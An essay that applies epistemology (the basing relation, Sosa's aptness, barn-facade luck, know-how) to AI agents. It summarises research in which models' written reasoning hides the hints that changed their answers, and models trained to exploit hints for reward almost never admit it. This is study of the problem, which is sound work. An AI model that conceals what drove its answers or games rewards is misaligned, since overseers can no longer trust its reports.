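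The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that most philosophers think a justified belief must be based on a reason, but that this isn't enough, because the reason may be bad. Kant's shopkeeper is a moral version of the problem. He has a good reason to charge fair prices, since cheating customers is wrong, but he doesn't charge them for that reason. An AI agent's action is based on the information that produced it. The record of a run shows which files the agent opened, but not which of them led to the action.

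### Changing a ground to see whether the action changes

On causal accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it in the right way. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, explains causes in terms of interventions. Roughly, a reason causes a belief if changing the reason, while holding fixed anything that could affect the belief by another route, would change the belief in a regular way. To apply this to the refund, a tester could change the limit in the policy from 30 days to 14, leave the angry message unchanged and run the agent again.

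Changing a ground is usually more informative than deleting it. An agent that finds no policy may look for another copy or ask a supervisor, which reveals little about how it used the original. Deletion can also pick out a cause that was never a reason. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man is so startled to see Sylvia that he spills his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused this belief but is not evidence for it. Similarly, a policy file might be so long that the model can no longer read an earlier instruction to refuse all refunds. Deleting the file would then change the decision even if the agent had ignored everything in it. Replacing 30 with 14 avoids this mistake because the file stays the same length.

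Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated such tests for language models in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the inputs were named "a" and "b" instead, it made the mistake once in 30 responses, so the names had misled it. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost about one or two dollars. Some edits changed a response for no apparent reason, for example by turning a character called Sarah into Anna, so one changed answer is weak evidence of what an agent acted on.

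On counterfactual accounts, a belief can also rest on a reason that did not cause it. These accounts respond to Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He understands it, but he badly wants the culprit to have been caught, and only his faith in the cards overcomes that wish. Lehrer thinks the argument could give the lawyer knowledge, while Alvin Goldman thinks it can't if the belief comes solely from the cards. Marshall Swain sided with Lehrer and held, very roughly, that a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent.

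A tester can apply Swain's idea by making the customer's message polite and checking whether the agent then approves the refund because of the policy. If it does, the agent has a sound reason it could have acted on, which is useful to know. But Goldman's view seems better for judging the original refund, since the policy played no part in it. Swain's account also has trouble telling which belief is based on which. Suppose a student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. She could have calculated the length from the swing time instead, so the account seems to make the swing time a reason for her belief about the length, although she got the swing time from the length. An agent makes a similar mistake if it copies a rule from a file into its notes and then cites the notes as confirmation of the file.

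*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes another account, in which a person's belief is based on a reason if they are disposed to revise or abandon the belief when they lose that reason. A tester could check this during a run by telling the agent, before it pays, that the policy does not cover this product, and seeing whether it still pays.

### When either ground would have been enough

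A table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle will stay up if you remove either the middle leg or the other four. Testing the middle leg and the corner legs separately would suggest that neither holds the table up. McCain discusses a similar case in which Sally has good reasons for a belief but also badly wants it to be true. Either the reasons or the desire would be enough to make her believe it, so she would still believe it if she lost her reasons. The simple removal test therefore wrongly implies that her belief does not rest on them. The remedy is to remove the wishful thinking first and then see whether her reasons make a difference.

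A tester can do the same for the refund agent by trying every combination of policy and message.

| What the agent acts on | Policy allows refund, angry customer | Policy allows refund, polite customer | Policy forbids refund, angry customer | Policy forbids refund, polite customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Approves | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| Anger alone | Approves | Refuses | Approves | Refuses |
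| Either one | Approves | Approves | Approves | Refuses |
| Only both together | Approves | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

All four agents approve the original refund. A tester who changed only one thing at a time from that case would conclude that the agent in the "either one" row acted on neither the policy nor the anger. The last column shows that this conclusion is wrong.

McCain also requires a person's good reasons to be enough without help from other causes. The agent that gives a refund only if the shop owes one and the customer is angry fails this requirement, because it would refuse a polite customer who is owed a refund. The agent that gives a refund if either condition holds passes, but it would also pay angry customers whom the shop owes nothing. An action can therefore rest on good grounds even though the agent's method is unsafe. The number of combinations to test also grows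 quickly, since ten possible grounds, each present or absent, give 1,024 cases.

### From the source to the action

Suppose Sally draws a conclusion from her evidence and then draws a second conclusion from the first. On McCain's account, her final belief rests directly only on the last step of her reasoning, and her original evidence supports it only if each earlier step was sound. The same is true of most agents' actions, because an agent often acts on its own summary of a tool's output rather than on the source.

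| Step | What should happen | How the support can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The shop's policy gives the current limit | The policy is out of date |
| Tool output | A search tool returns the relevant passage | The tool returns an old copy, cuts off the exceptions or makes up an answer |
| Summary | The agent notes the limit and its conditions | The agent shortens "30 days for some products" to "30 days" |
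| Action | The agent approves the refund because of its note | The agent approves it because the customer is angry |

To find the faulty step, a tester can put an unusual number of days, such as 23, in a test copy of the policy and check which later steps still contain it. If 23 appears in the tool's output but not in the agent's notes, the agent lost it when writing the notes.

An agent's written reasoning may not reveal such a loss. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that departed from a source when their task was to be faithful to it. GPT-4o, an older model, usually departed without saying so and discussed the document's structure in its reasoning instead. Claude Sonnet wrote reasoning that looked responsible, but it assessed whether the material was safe instead of doing the task. Models that explicitly reasoned about being faithful almost always stayed faithful to the source.

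### Whether a tool can add support

Many agent frameworks treat whatever a tool returns as an observation. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (January 2026), Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar argue that this leads systems to treat some claims as better supported than they are. They define a claim's support as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step adds support only if it introduces a new observation or a new, independently verified rule. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly supported claim passes through a tool and the system treats the output as strongly supported, although no step has added support.

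In the paper's main example, an agent queries a "risk expert" that is another language model. The expert's output rates the risk as high. The software records this output as an observation, although nobody has observed anything, and the agent bases its recommendation on it.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that circular justification is inevitable in any system that

1. treats the agent's claims and its tools' outputs as interchangeable,
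2. accepts every tool result as an observation, and
3. lets claims from language models affect how firmly it asserts other claims.

Such a system lets an agent make a claim, ask a second model about it and count the reply as evidence for the claim.

Tools can still provide evidence. If the refund agent guesses that the limit is 30 days and then looks it up in the shop's live database, the record it finds supports the claim. Romanchuk and Bondar allow for this by separating tools that observe the world, such as database queries and sensors, from tools that compute results from existing observations and tools that generate new claims. Only tools that generate claims, such as language models, cannot supply observations.

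But these labels are not enough to identify good evidence. A broken database query that always returns an empty list counts as an observing tool, but its output doesn't support any claim. A reviewer that generates claims can provide good evidence if its past reviews have been accurate. Suppose half of an agent's claims are correct, and a reviewing model approves 90 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Its approval raises the probability that a claim is correct from 50 to about 82 per cent. If the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the agent and approves 90 per cent of both correct and wrong claims, its approval leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

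Romanchuk and Bondar would object that even an ideal language model produces only claims. But human witnesses also produce claims, and one can support another if their mistakes are independent. A reviewer's record is a set of observations, so even their definition seems to allow for it. Their argument does succeed against a system that never checks its reviewer's past performance, because it would treat both reviewers in the example alike.

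### Good results with wrong explanations

An agent can also misunderstand why its action worked. Chacón Sartori tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on two kinds of technical task. In each round the model looked at measurements, suggested what was holding back performance, chose a change and saw the result.

For compiler optimisation, the agent tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. The measurements gave only indirect clues about what was happening inside the processor. For hyperparameter tuning, the agent adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes to settings such as the learning rate, and it could see directly whether the network's errors were falling. An action counted as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation counted as successful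 if the measurements changed as it predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Successful explanations | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% | +31 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 |

In one program, the model said that its change would help the processor find data in its fast memory, the cache. The program got faster by at most 1.3 per cent, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the tuning task, the model correctly worked out that a new training method had made learning unstable. It then chose a remedy that failed, and the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

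The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size. The tuning experiment had only ten rounds on one network, and the two tasks differed in more than how much the model could observe. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that he did not vary observability on its own, that two tasks cannot establish a general pattern, and that his explanation scores could be off by 10 to 15 points. His test could fail a correct explanation if the effect was too small to measure, or pass a wrong one by coincidence. In a side experiment that varied how much of its own history the model saw, the average rate of successful actions on the compiler task never exceeded 33 per cent.

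He concludes that the compiler successes were a form of epistemic luck and that the model's actions lacked a proper basis in its explanations. Neither conclusion follows from the numbers. To find out whether an explanation produced an action, he would have had to change the explanation and see whether the model chose differently. The failures in the tuning task are no evidence of a missing basis, because a doctor can base a prescription on a correct diagnosis and the drug can still fail.

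A wrong explanation does not make a success lucky. Chicken sexers are said to sort newly hatched chicks into males and females very accurately without being able to say how they do it. If that is true, their success is not an accident, and a sexer who wrongly credited the colour of the feathers would sort just as well. Chacón Sartori recognises this tacit expertise but thinks language models are the opposite, because they can always give an explanation. But people often give false explanations too. He cites a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that healthy people routinely invent plausible reasons for their choices.

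To tell whether the compiler successes were lucky, one could compare the 72 per cent with the success rate of instructions chosen at random, and then try the model on new programs. If it did much better than chance on both the original and the new programs, its choices would probably reflect a sound rule of thumb. Whether that amounts to know-how is a question about competence. The false explanation would still mislead anyone who relied on it, for example by buying a processor with a larger cache.

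### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers can compare a model's explanation with the actual basis of its answer more directly by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

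Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this work to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He gave them 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9 per cent, the highest. The overall share was 69.7 per cent when a model judged the responses, but 82.6 per cent when a system searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to authority.

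| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata includes this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

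The key-phrase rules counted any mention of the professor, but the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentioned the professor and then gave an unrelated argument for the same answer could satisfy the rules but not the judge. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, his broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. He ran each question only once with each hint and once without a hint, so some changes of answer may have been due to chance.

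Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers.

Because Young's hints were all wrong, a careful grader would at least notice the wrong answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases that are harder to catch. The models first answered a question wrongly, then got it right after the user added a tentative suggestion, which their reasoning never mentioned. The models openly deferred to the user in only three other cases, which the paper discarded. A grader who saw only the second attempt would find a correct answer and an argument for it, with no sign that the model had needed the user's guess.

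Following a hint can be reasonable if the source is reliable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) examined whether three small models took reliability into account. The researchers told the models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right, and ran most questions 500 times with and without each hint. The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend. On average, each source raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount. An increase of 1 would raise a probability of 10 per cent to 23 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 73 per cent.

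They then told two of the models how accurate the source was. With four possible answers, a source that is right 25 per cent of the time does no better than guessing, so its advice should have no effect. A source that is never right should make the models less likely to choose the answer it suggests. Both models still moved substantially towards the suggestion in both cases, although they moved away from an answer when told directly that it was wrong. A removal test would correctly show that the hint was a basis for these answers, but the hint did not support them.

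Training can make models more open about being influenced by hints. In a number puzzle from *CRoS* (2026), seven models trained in different ways all switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0. Most invented a justification for 0. A model trained with the paper's method, which rewards reasoning that affects the answer, wrote that the next number should be 0 to match the answer provided. Its explanation was more honest, but the hint was still a bad reason to choose 0.

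Results with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them helped a second model predict which edits to a prompt would change the first model's behaviour.

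### Acting against one's own assessment

In the hint experiments, models gave respectable reasons for answers they had based on poor reasons. The reverse may also be possible. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, considers agents that keep a conclusion while judging that their evidence does not justify it, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

In his main example, an agent correctly reasons from a program's source code that the program has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't point to a mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. The obvious remedy is a veto that makes the agent drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

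Agolli argues that a veto can make an agent worse. He imagines 1,000 conclusions that have received such a warning, of which 900 rest on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. The agent has an internal signal that appears in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. The agent's self-assessment cannot use that signal but can draw on some other information.

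| | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the conclusion, self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Agent keeps the conclusion, self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Agent drops the conclusion | 5 | 855 |

If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. It would score 0 if it dropped every conclusion and −800 if it kept them all. A veto would remove the conclusions in the middle row and reduce the score to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it is wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where a veto would overrule the agent.

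Other agents should instead defer to their self-assessment. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although numbers in that ledger are not unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly rejects this reasoning, so it should drop the conclusion. A conflict between a conclusion and a self-assessment does not by itself show which is wrong, and training an agent to avoid such conflicts might merely teach it to approve whatever it already believes.

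He therefore proposes that an agent should check a conclusion after a negative self-assessment, but should have to drop it only if there is evidence that doing so improves its judgment. In his example, 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 that both sides accept, so the disputed ones are worth checking. He also thinks an agent may have good reason to delay an irreversible action even if it is right to keep its conclusion. For example, a refund agent that doubts its policy file should look for a newer one before it pays, even if it still believes the limit is 30 days.

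The figures are invented to show what is possible, and Agolli says that nobody has yet shown that a real system works this way. Researchers have found that a model's internal states can reveal its errors better than its own reports do. In one comparison, a classifier that read those states scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for the model's own judgment and 0.5 for guessing. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, so the comparison does not show that models can detect sound reasoning.

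He suggests testing for akrasia with two interventions. If the agent is akratic, strengthening or weakening the internal signal should change which conclusions it keeps but not how it assesses them. Changing the reviewer's record should change its assessments, but when the signal is strong, the agent should still keep the same conclusions.

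## Competence and who gets the credit for a success

An agent that acts on good grounds may still deserve little credit for its success. Someone else may have found those grounds, or the software around the model may have corrected its mistakes before they did harm. The agent's share of the credit depends on its competence, meaning its ability to succeed reliably at a kind of task in suitable conditions.

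Ernest Sosa built a theory of knowledge on this idea and explained it by comparing a believer to an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it comes from the archer's skill. It is apt if it hits the target because of that skill. Suppose a gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back into the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill doesn't explain the hit.

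For Sosa, an apt belief is knowledge, at least of a basic kind. Smith reasoned well about the ten coins and reached a true conclusion, but his reasoning doesn't explain why the conclusion was true. Likewise, the refund agent read its file correctly but relied on a stale rule, and its action was correct only because of the product category.

The meaning of "because" matters here, since an archer's skill never explains a hit on its own. The bow and the still air contribute too. Sosa says that an apt success *manifests* a competence, much as a glass that shatters on a stone floor manifests its fragility. If a bomb goes off beside the glass as it falls, the blast would have broken even a sturdy cup, so the breakage does not manifest the glass's fragility. Sosa treats manifestation as basic and gives no formula for it, so the harder cases are open to dispute.

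### Skill, condition and situation

Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts: skill, condition and situation. A good driver who is asleep still has the skill but is in no condition to use it. The same driver, awake and sober on a sheet of ice, has the skill and is in the right condition but is in the wrong situation.

| Part | For an AI agent | How a refund agent could lack it |
|---|---|---|
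| Skill | What training has made the model able to do | It can't count the days between two dates |
| Condition | The state the model is in during the run, including what it can still read of its earlier work | A long conversation has pushed the policy out of the text it can read |
| Situation | The tools, files and people it depends on | The policy file is out of date |

The agent with the stale file has the skill and is in good condition, so it would be helped by a new file rather than by more training in reading policies.

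A tester who blames everything on the situation lets the agent off rather lightly, because a good driver slows down on ice. Sosa's later work describes a huntress who must choose which shots to take as well as how to take them. Her best successes come partly from judging correctly that a target is within her range. Similarly, an agent that could tell when a file was likely to be stale would have a skill that the refund agent may lack.

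### Apt but unsafe, safe but not apt

An apt success can be unsafe, meaning that the same method could easily have failed. Suppose an archer shoots well on a windy day, and a gust that would have ruined the shot crosses the field a second after the arrow lands. She could easily have missed, but her success is still apt because no gust touched the arrow and she hit the target through skill.

A success can also be safe without being apt. In a case of Duncan Pritchard's, a man called Temp reads a room's temperature from a broken thermometer whose reading changes at random. Whenever he looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp could not easily be wrong, but this is because of the helper rather than his own ability. Similarly, a model might guess the amount of every refund while a separate program corrects each payment before it goes out. Every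 customer would get the right amount, but the model would deserve none of the credit. A tester could discover this by switching off the second program, but not by checking only the final payments.

### One real barn

The best-known case of an apt but unsafe belief is one Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry, driving through a district of painted barn fronts, happens to look at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. Henry is lucky only in where he looks. He sees the barn itself, whereas Smith's evidence was about the wrong man.

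Philosophers who deny that Henry knows point out that he would have believed the same thing about any of the fakes. Pritchard, one of them, concludes that knowledge needs safety as well as ability. He accepts that an archer who happens to pick the only target without an invisible force field around it has achieved something by hitting it, but he thinks knowledge takes more than this kind of achievement.

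Sosa holds that Henry does know. His eyesight is good, he is looking at a barn in daylight, and he is right because he can recognise barns. Sosa says Henry lacks only a higher kind of knowledge, which would require him to judge competently that his belief is apt. John Greco also explains knowledge through ability, but he argues that abilities are relative to an environment, and that Henry can't tell barns from other things in this one.

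Intuitions don't settle the matter. Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne showed in 2005 that they shift with small changes to the story, and David Colaço and colleagues found in a 2014 experiment that older people were less willing than younger ones to say that Henry knows. It is also circular to defend the safety condition by saying that Henry doesn't know, and then explain that he doesn't know because his belief is unsafe.

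John Hyman holds that a fact can be someone's reason for acting only if they know it. Hughes (2015), in *Essays on the Nature and Roles of Knowledge*, argues that cases of environmental luck, such as Henry's, count against this. If Henry pulls over to photograph the barn, we would naturally say that he stopped because there was a barn there, whether or not he knew it.

Suppose an AI agent has to pay a supplier, and the company's archive holds 40 letters giving the supplier's bank details. Fraudsters forged 39 of them, each with a different account number. The agent opens the genuine letter, checks the letterhead, reads the number correctly and pays the right account, but it would have accepted any of the forgeries.

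On Sosa's view the payment is apt, because the agent succeeded by reading a sound document well. Pritchard would say the agent did not know it was paying the supplier. Greco would add that the agent lacks the ability to identify the supplier's account in this archive. Sosa seems right about the reading, but Greco's point matters more to the company. If the agent is equally likely to open any of the letters next time, it has a 1 in 40 chance of paying the right account, and reading well won't improve those odds.

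The refund agent's success was also unsafe, but unlike the payment agent's, it was not apt, because its document was wrong. The two runs should not get the same label. The payment agent used good evidence and needs a way to detect forgeries, or a cleaner archive, while the refund agent never had good evidence about the product's current limit.

### Knowledge that other people supply

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2007 that we know a great deal for which we deserve little credit. In her example, Morris arrives in Chicago by train and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city well and gives him perfect directions. Morris now knows where the tower is, but he is right mainly because the passer-by knew the way.

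This creates a dilemma for theories like Sosa's. If knowledge requires the believer's ability to be the main explanation of the success, Morris doesn't know the way. If the ability only has to play some part, Smith seems to know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because his careful reasoning played a part.

Sosa and Greco reply that credit can be partial. Greco compares Morris to a footballer who receives a brilliant pass in front of an open goal and taps the ball in. Most of the credit belongs to the player who passed, but the scorer deserves some. If the same pass had bounced into the net off the head of a player who wasn't paying attention, that player would deserve none.

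Partial credit escapes the dilemma only if Morris's ability helped to make his belief *true*, not just to form it. His ability probably did help a little, since he chose an adult to ask and would presumably have asked somebody else if the answer had sounded absurd. Smith's reasoning, however, explains why he holds his belief but not why it is true.

Agents depend on testimony even more than people do, since nearly everything they act on comes from files, tools and other models. An agent that looks up the current policy and pays a correct refund owes most of its success to whoever wrote the policy. How much credit the agent deserves depends on whether it can tell good sources from bad ones. A tester can check this by replacing the policy with an anonymous forum post that gives the same limit and seeing whether the agent still relies on it. The small models that Guo and colleagues studied did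 badly on a test of this kind, because they moved towards a source's answers even after learning that it was never right. When such a model follows a good source, its success is closer to luck than to competence.

### Whether skill tolerates more luck than knowledge

A clown and a clumsy person may take the same tumble, but only the clown does it on purpose, partly because the clown knows how. Gilbert Ryle used this contrast in 1949 to argue that knowing how to do something is an ability rather than knowledge of facts. If he was right, the kinds of luck that rule out factual knowledge might not rule out know-how.

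In 2019, J. Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd tested whether know-how tolerates more luck than factual knowledge, using a case much like the archive of forged letters. Charlie wants to learn how to change a light bulb. Pranksters have filled a library shelf with fake manuals containing wrong instructions, and he happens to pick the only genuine one. Participants tended to agree that Charlie knows how to change a light bulb. But those without philosophical training also generally agreed that he knows *that* this is the way to do it, so the case doesn't show that know-how tolerates more luck.

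In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) used cases in which the luck is harder to dispute. Each participant read one story in either a lucky or an ordinary version. In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague got a promotion. In the lucky version, he wrongly believes that Ed got it and that a certain email address is Ed's. Susan got the promotion, and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In the ordinary version, he is right about both the promotion and the address.

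Participants then rated three statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree): that the character knew the relevant fact, knew how to do the thing, and did it intentionally. The studies had 1,109 participants after exclusions. The table gives the average rating for the ordinary version first, then for the lucky one.

| Story | Knew the fact | Knew how | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
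| Message reaches the right person after two mistakes (3 variants) | 33 / −14 | 40 / 4 | 43 / −10 |
| Employee wants to lose a lottery, and loses | 42 / 15 | 39 / −7 | 44 / 2 |
| Guide follows a mirage and finds hidden water | 9 / −26 | 18 / −19 | 28 / −11 |
| Spy sends a signal on time by a stopped clock | 40 / −12 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 14 |
| The same, asking about that Tuesday and that device | 41 / −13 | 46 / 31 | 46 / 12 |

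Luck reduced all three ratings in every story, except that it had no significant effect on the rating of the spy's know-how in the first version. Pavese and colleagues suspected people had taken the statement to mean that the spy *usually* knows how to send a signal on time. When they asked about that particular Tuesday and device, luck lowered the rating, but only to 31, so most of the agreement remained.

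Pavese and colleagues conclude that acting intentionally depends partly on factual knowledge of how to reach one's goal. A statistical analysis of the first study fits this conclusion, since luck affected the ratings for "intentionally" partly through the ratings for knowing the fact and then for knowing how. But this path accounted for only about a fifth of the effect, and the analysis can't show that one judgment produced the next, because each participant made all three about the same story.

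The spy's case is the closest of these to the refund agent's, and the ratings make sense in Sosa's terms: the spy keeps her skill although her situation has failed. A success can therefore involve too much luck to count as an exercise of a skill, even though the agent still has that skill. A tester should say whether the evidence shows that an agent knows how to handle refunds in general or that it handled a particular refund through that know-how, since the first may be true without the second.

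The same work helps with the compiler agent in Chacón Sartori's experiment, which chose instructions that worked but explained them wrongly. In an example that Pavese and colleagues take from Katherine Hawley, Susie believes that her smoking annoys Joe, but he is actually annoyed by the way she taps the cigarette box whenever she smokes. She annoys him, but not intentionally, because she is wrong about which of her actions does it. The compiler agent, by contrast, had the means right as long as the instruction it chose made the program faster, and was wrong only about the mechanism. Its mistaken theory about the processor is therefore no reason to deny that it knows how to make the program faster.

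### What a model can do and what it does in a test

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how it shows on a particular occasion. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, illustrate the distinction with a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one. Comparisons can also be unfair because people often get instructions and practice trials, while models have to start without either.

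Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This condition separates a model that can't do something from one that hasn't attempted it, perhaps because the request was unclear. To test for a capability, an evaluator has to bring about something that works like trying, for instance with a better prompt or some further training.

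If an evaluator has to train a model on thousands of solved examples before it succeeds, the training may have created the ability instead of revealing it. Conditional accounts of ability also face an objection from Keith Lehrer. A man with a morbid horror of red sweets would eat one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to eat one. A model whose training makes it refuse every question about chemistry is similar. The conditional account still implies that the model is able to answer, which is useful to someone worried about misuse, because another person may find a way round the refusal.

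The word "reliably" is meant to exclude lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model as capable of a task if its probability of success is at least some threshold δ. With δ set at 0.9, a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts is not capable of it. Tasks with a probability close to zero are out of reach, and those in between are at the edge of what the model can learn.

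The refund agent would still pass any such threshold on its original order, so passing is little evidence of competence unless the threshold applies to a range of orders.

### Competence by unfamiliar means

People make two opposite mistakes about machine abilities. One is anthropomorphism, which is reading human tendencies into a model's output too readily. The other, which Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias, is dismissing an ability because the model doesn't exercise it in a human way, or holding the model to standards that people don't meet either.

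Van Duijn and colleagues describe evidence that some language models add and multiply using a collection of rules of thumb, each for a narrow pattern of numbers, rather than a general procedure like the one children learn at school. On Sosa's account, an archer can be competent without drawing the bow in the usual way, so this evidence alone doesn't show that the models can't do arithmetic.

How an agent succeeds still matters if its method stops working when the case changes. In another study that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, the models' performance collapsed, and the street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible roads. That map was bad because it misled the models, and it would have been just as bad for human drivers.

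*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth, provided that it reliably tracks it. This is a reasonable warning against demanding human-like understanding, but it is too weak as an account of competence. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are also reliably true, and competence requires that the reliability come from the system that gets the credit.

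### Dividing the credit between model and harness

When an AI agent succeeds, the system that gets the credit could be the model alone or the model together with its harness. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize, shows how much can depend on this choice. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

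The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the context window.

Scores for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, show why we can't credit 70 points to the model and 30 to the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

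| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Gain from more effort | 45.2 points | 0.6 points | |

The best of these four scores is 81.1 points higher than the worst. If we raise the effort first and then add the adapter, effort seems to contribute 45.2 points and the adapter 35.9. In the opposite order, the adapter seems to contribute 80.5 points and effort only 0.6. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages the two orders and gives 22.9 points to effort and 58.2 to the adapter. This is a fair way to divide the gain, but it doesn't identify a true share for each, because how much one adds depends on whether the other is already in place.

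Sosa's three parts are more helpful because they separate the model's skill from its condition. The adapter contains no solutions or information about the games. It lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning, which affects its condition but not its skill. Without the adapter, the model is like a strong chess player who forgets her analysis after every move and has to continue from whatever she wrote down. Her results would suffer, but they would be poor evidence of how well she understands chess. On this reading, the 100 per cent reflects the model's skill more than the harness's.

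ARC Prize still has a sensible reason to keep the standard harness. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and deciding what to write down is also a skill. The harness can affect which model looks better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). That score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the same setup, but in ARC Prize's results table Fable is slightly behind, with 97.7 per cent to Astra's 100.

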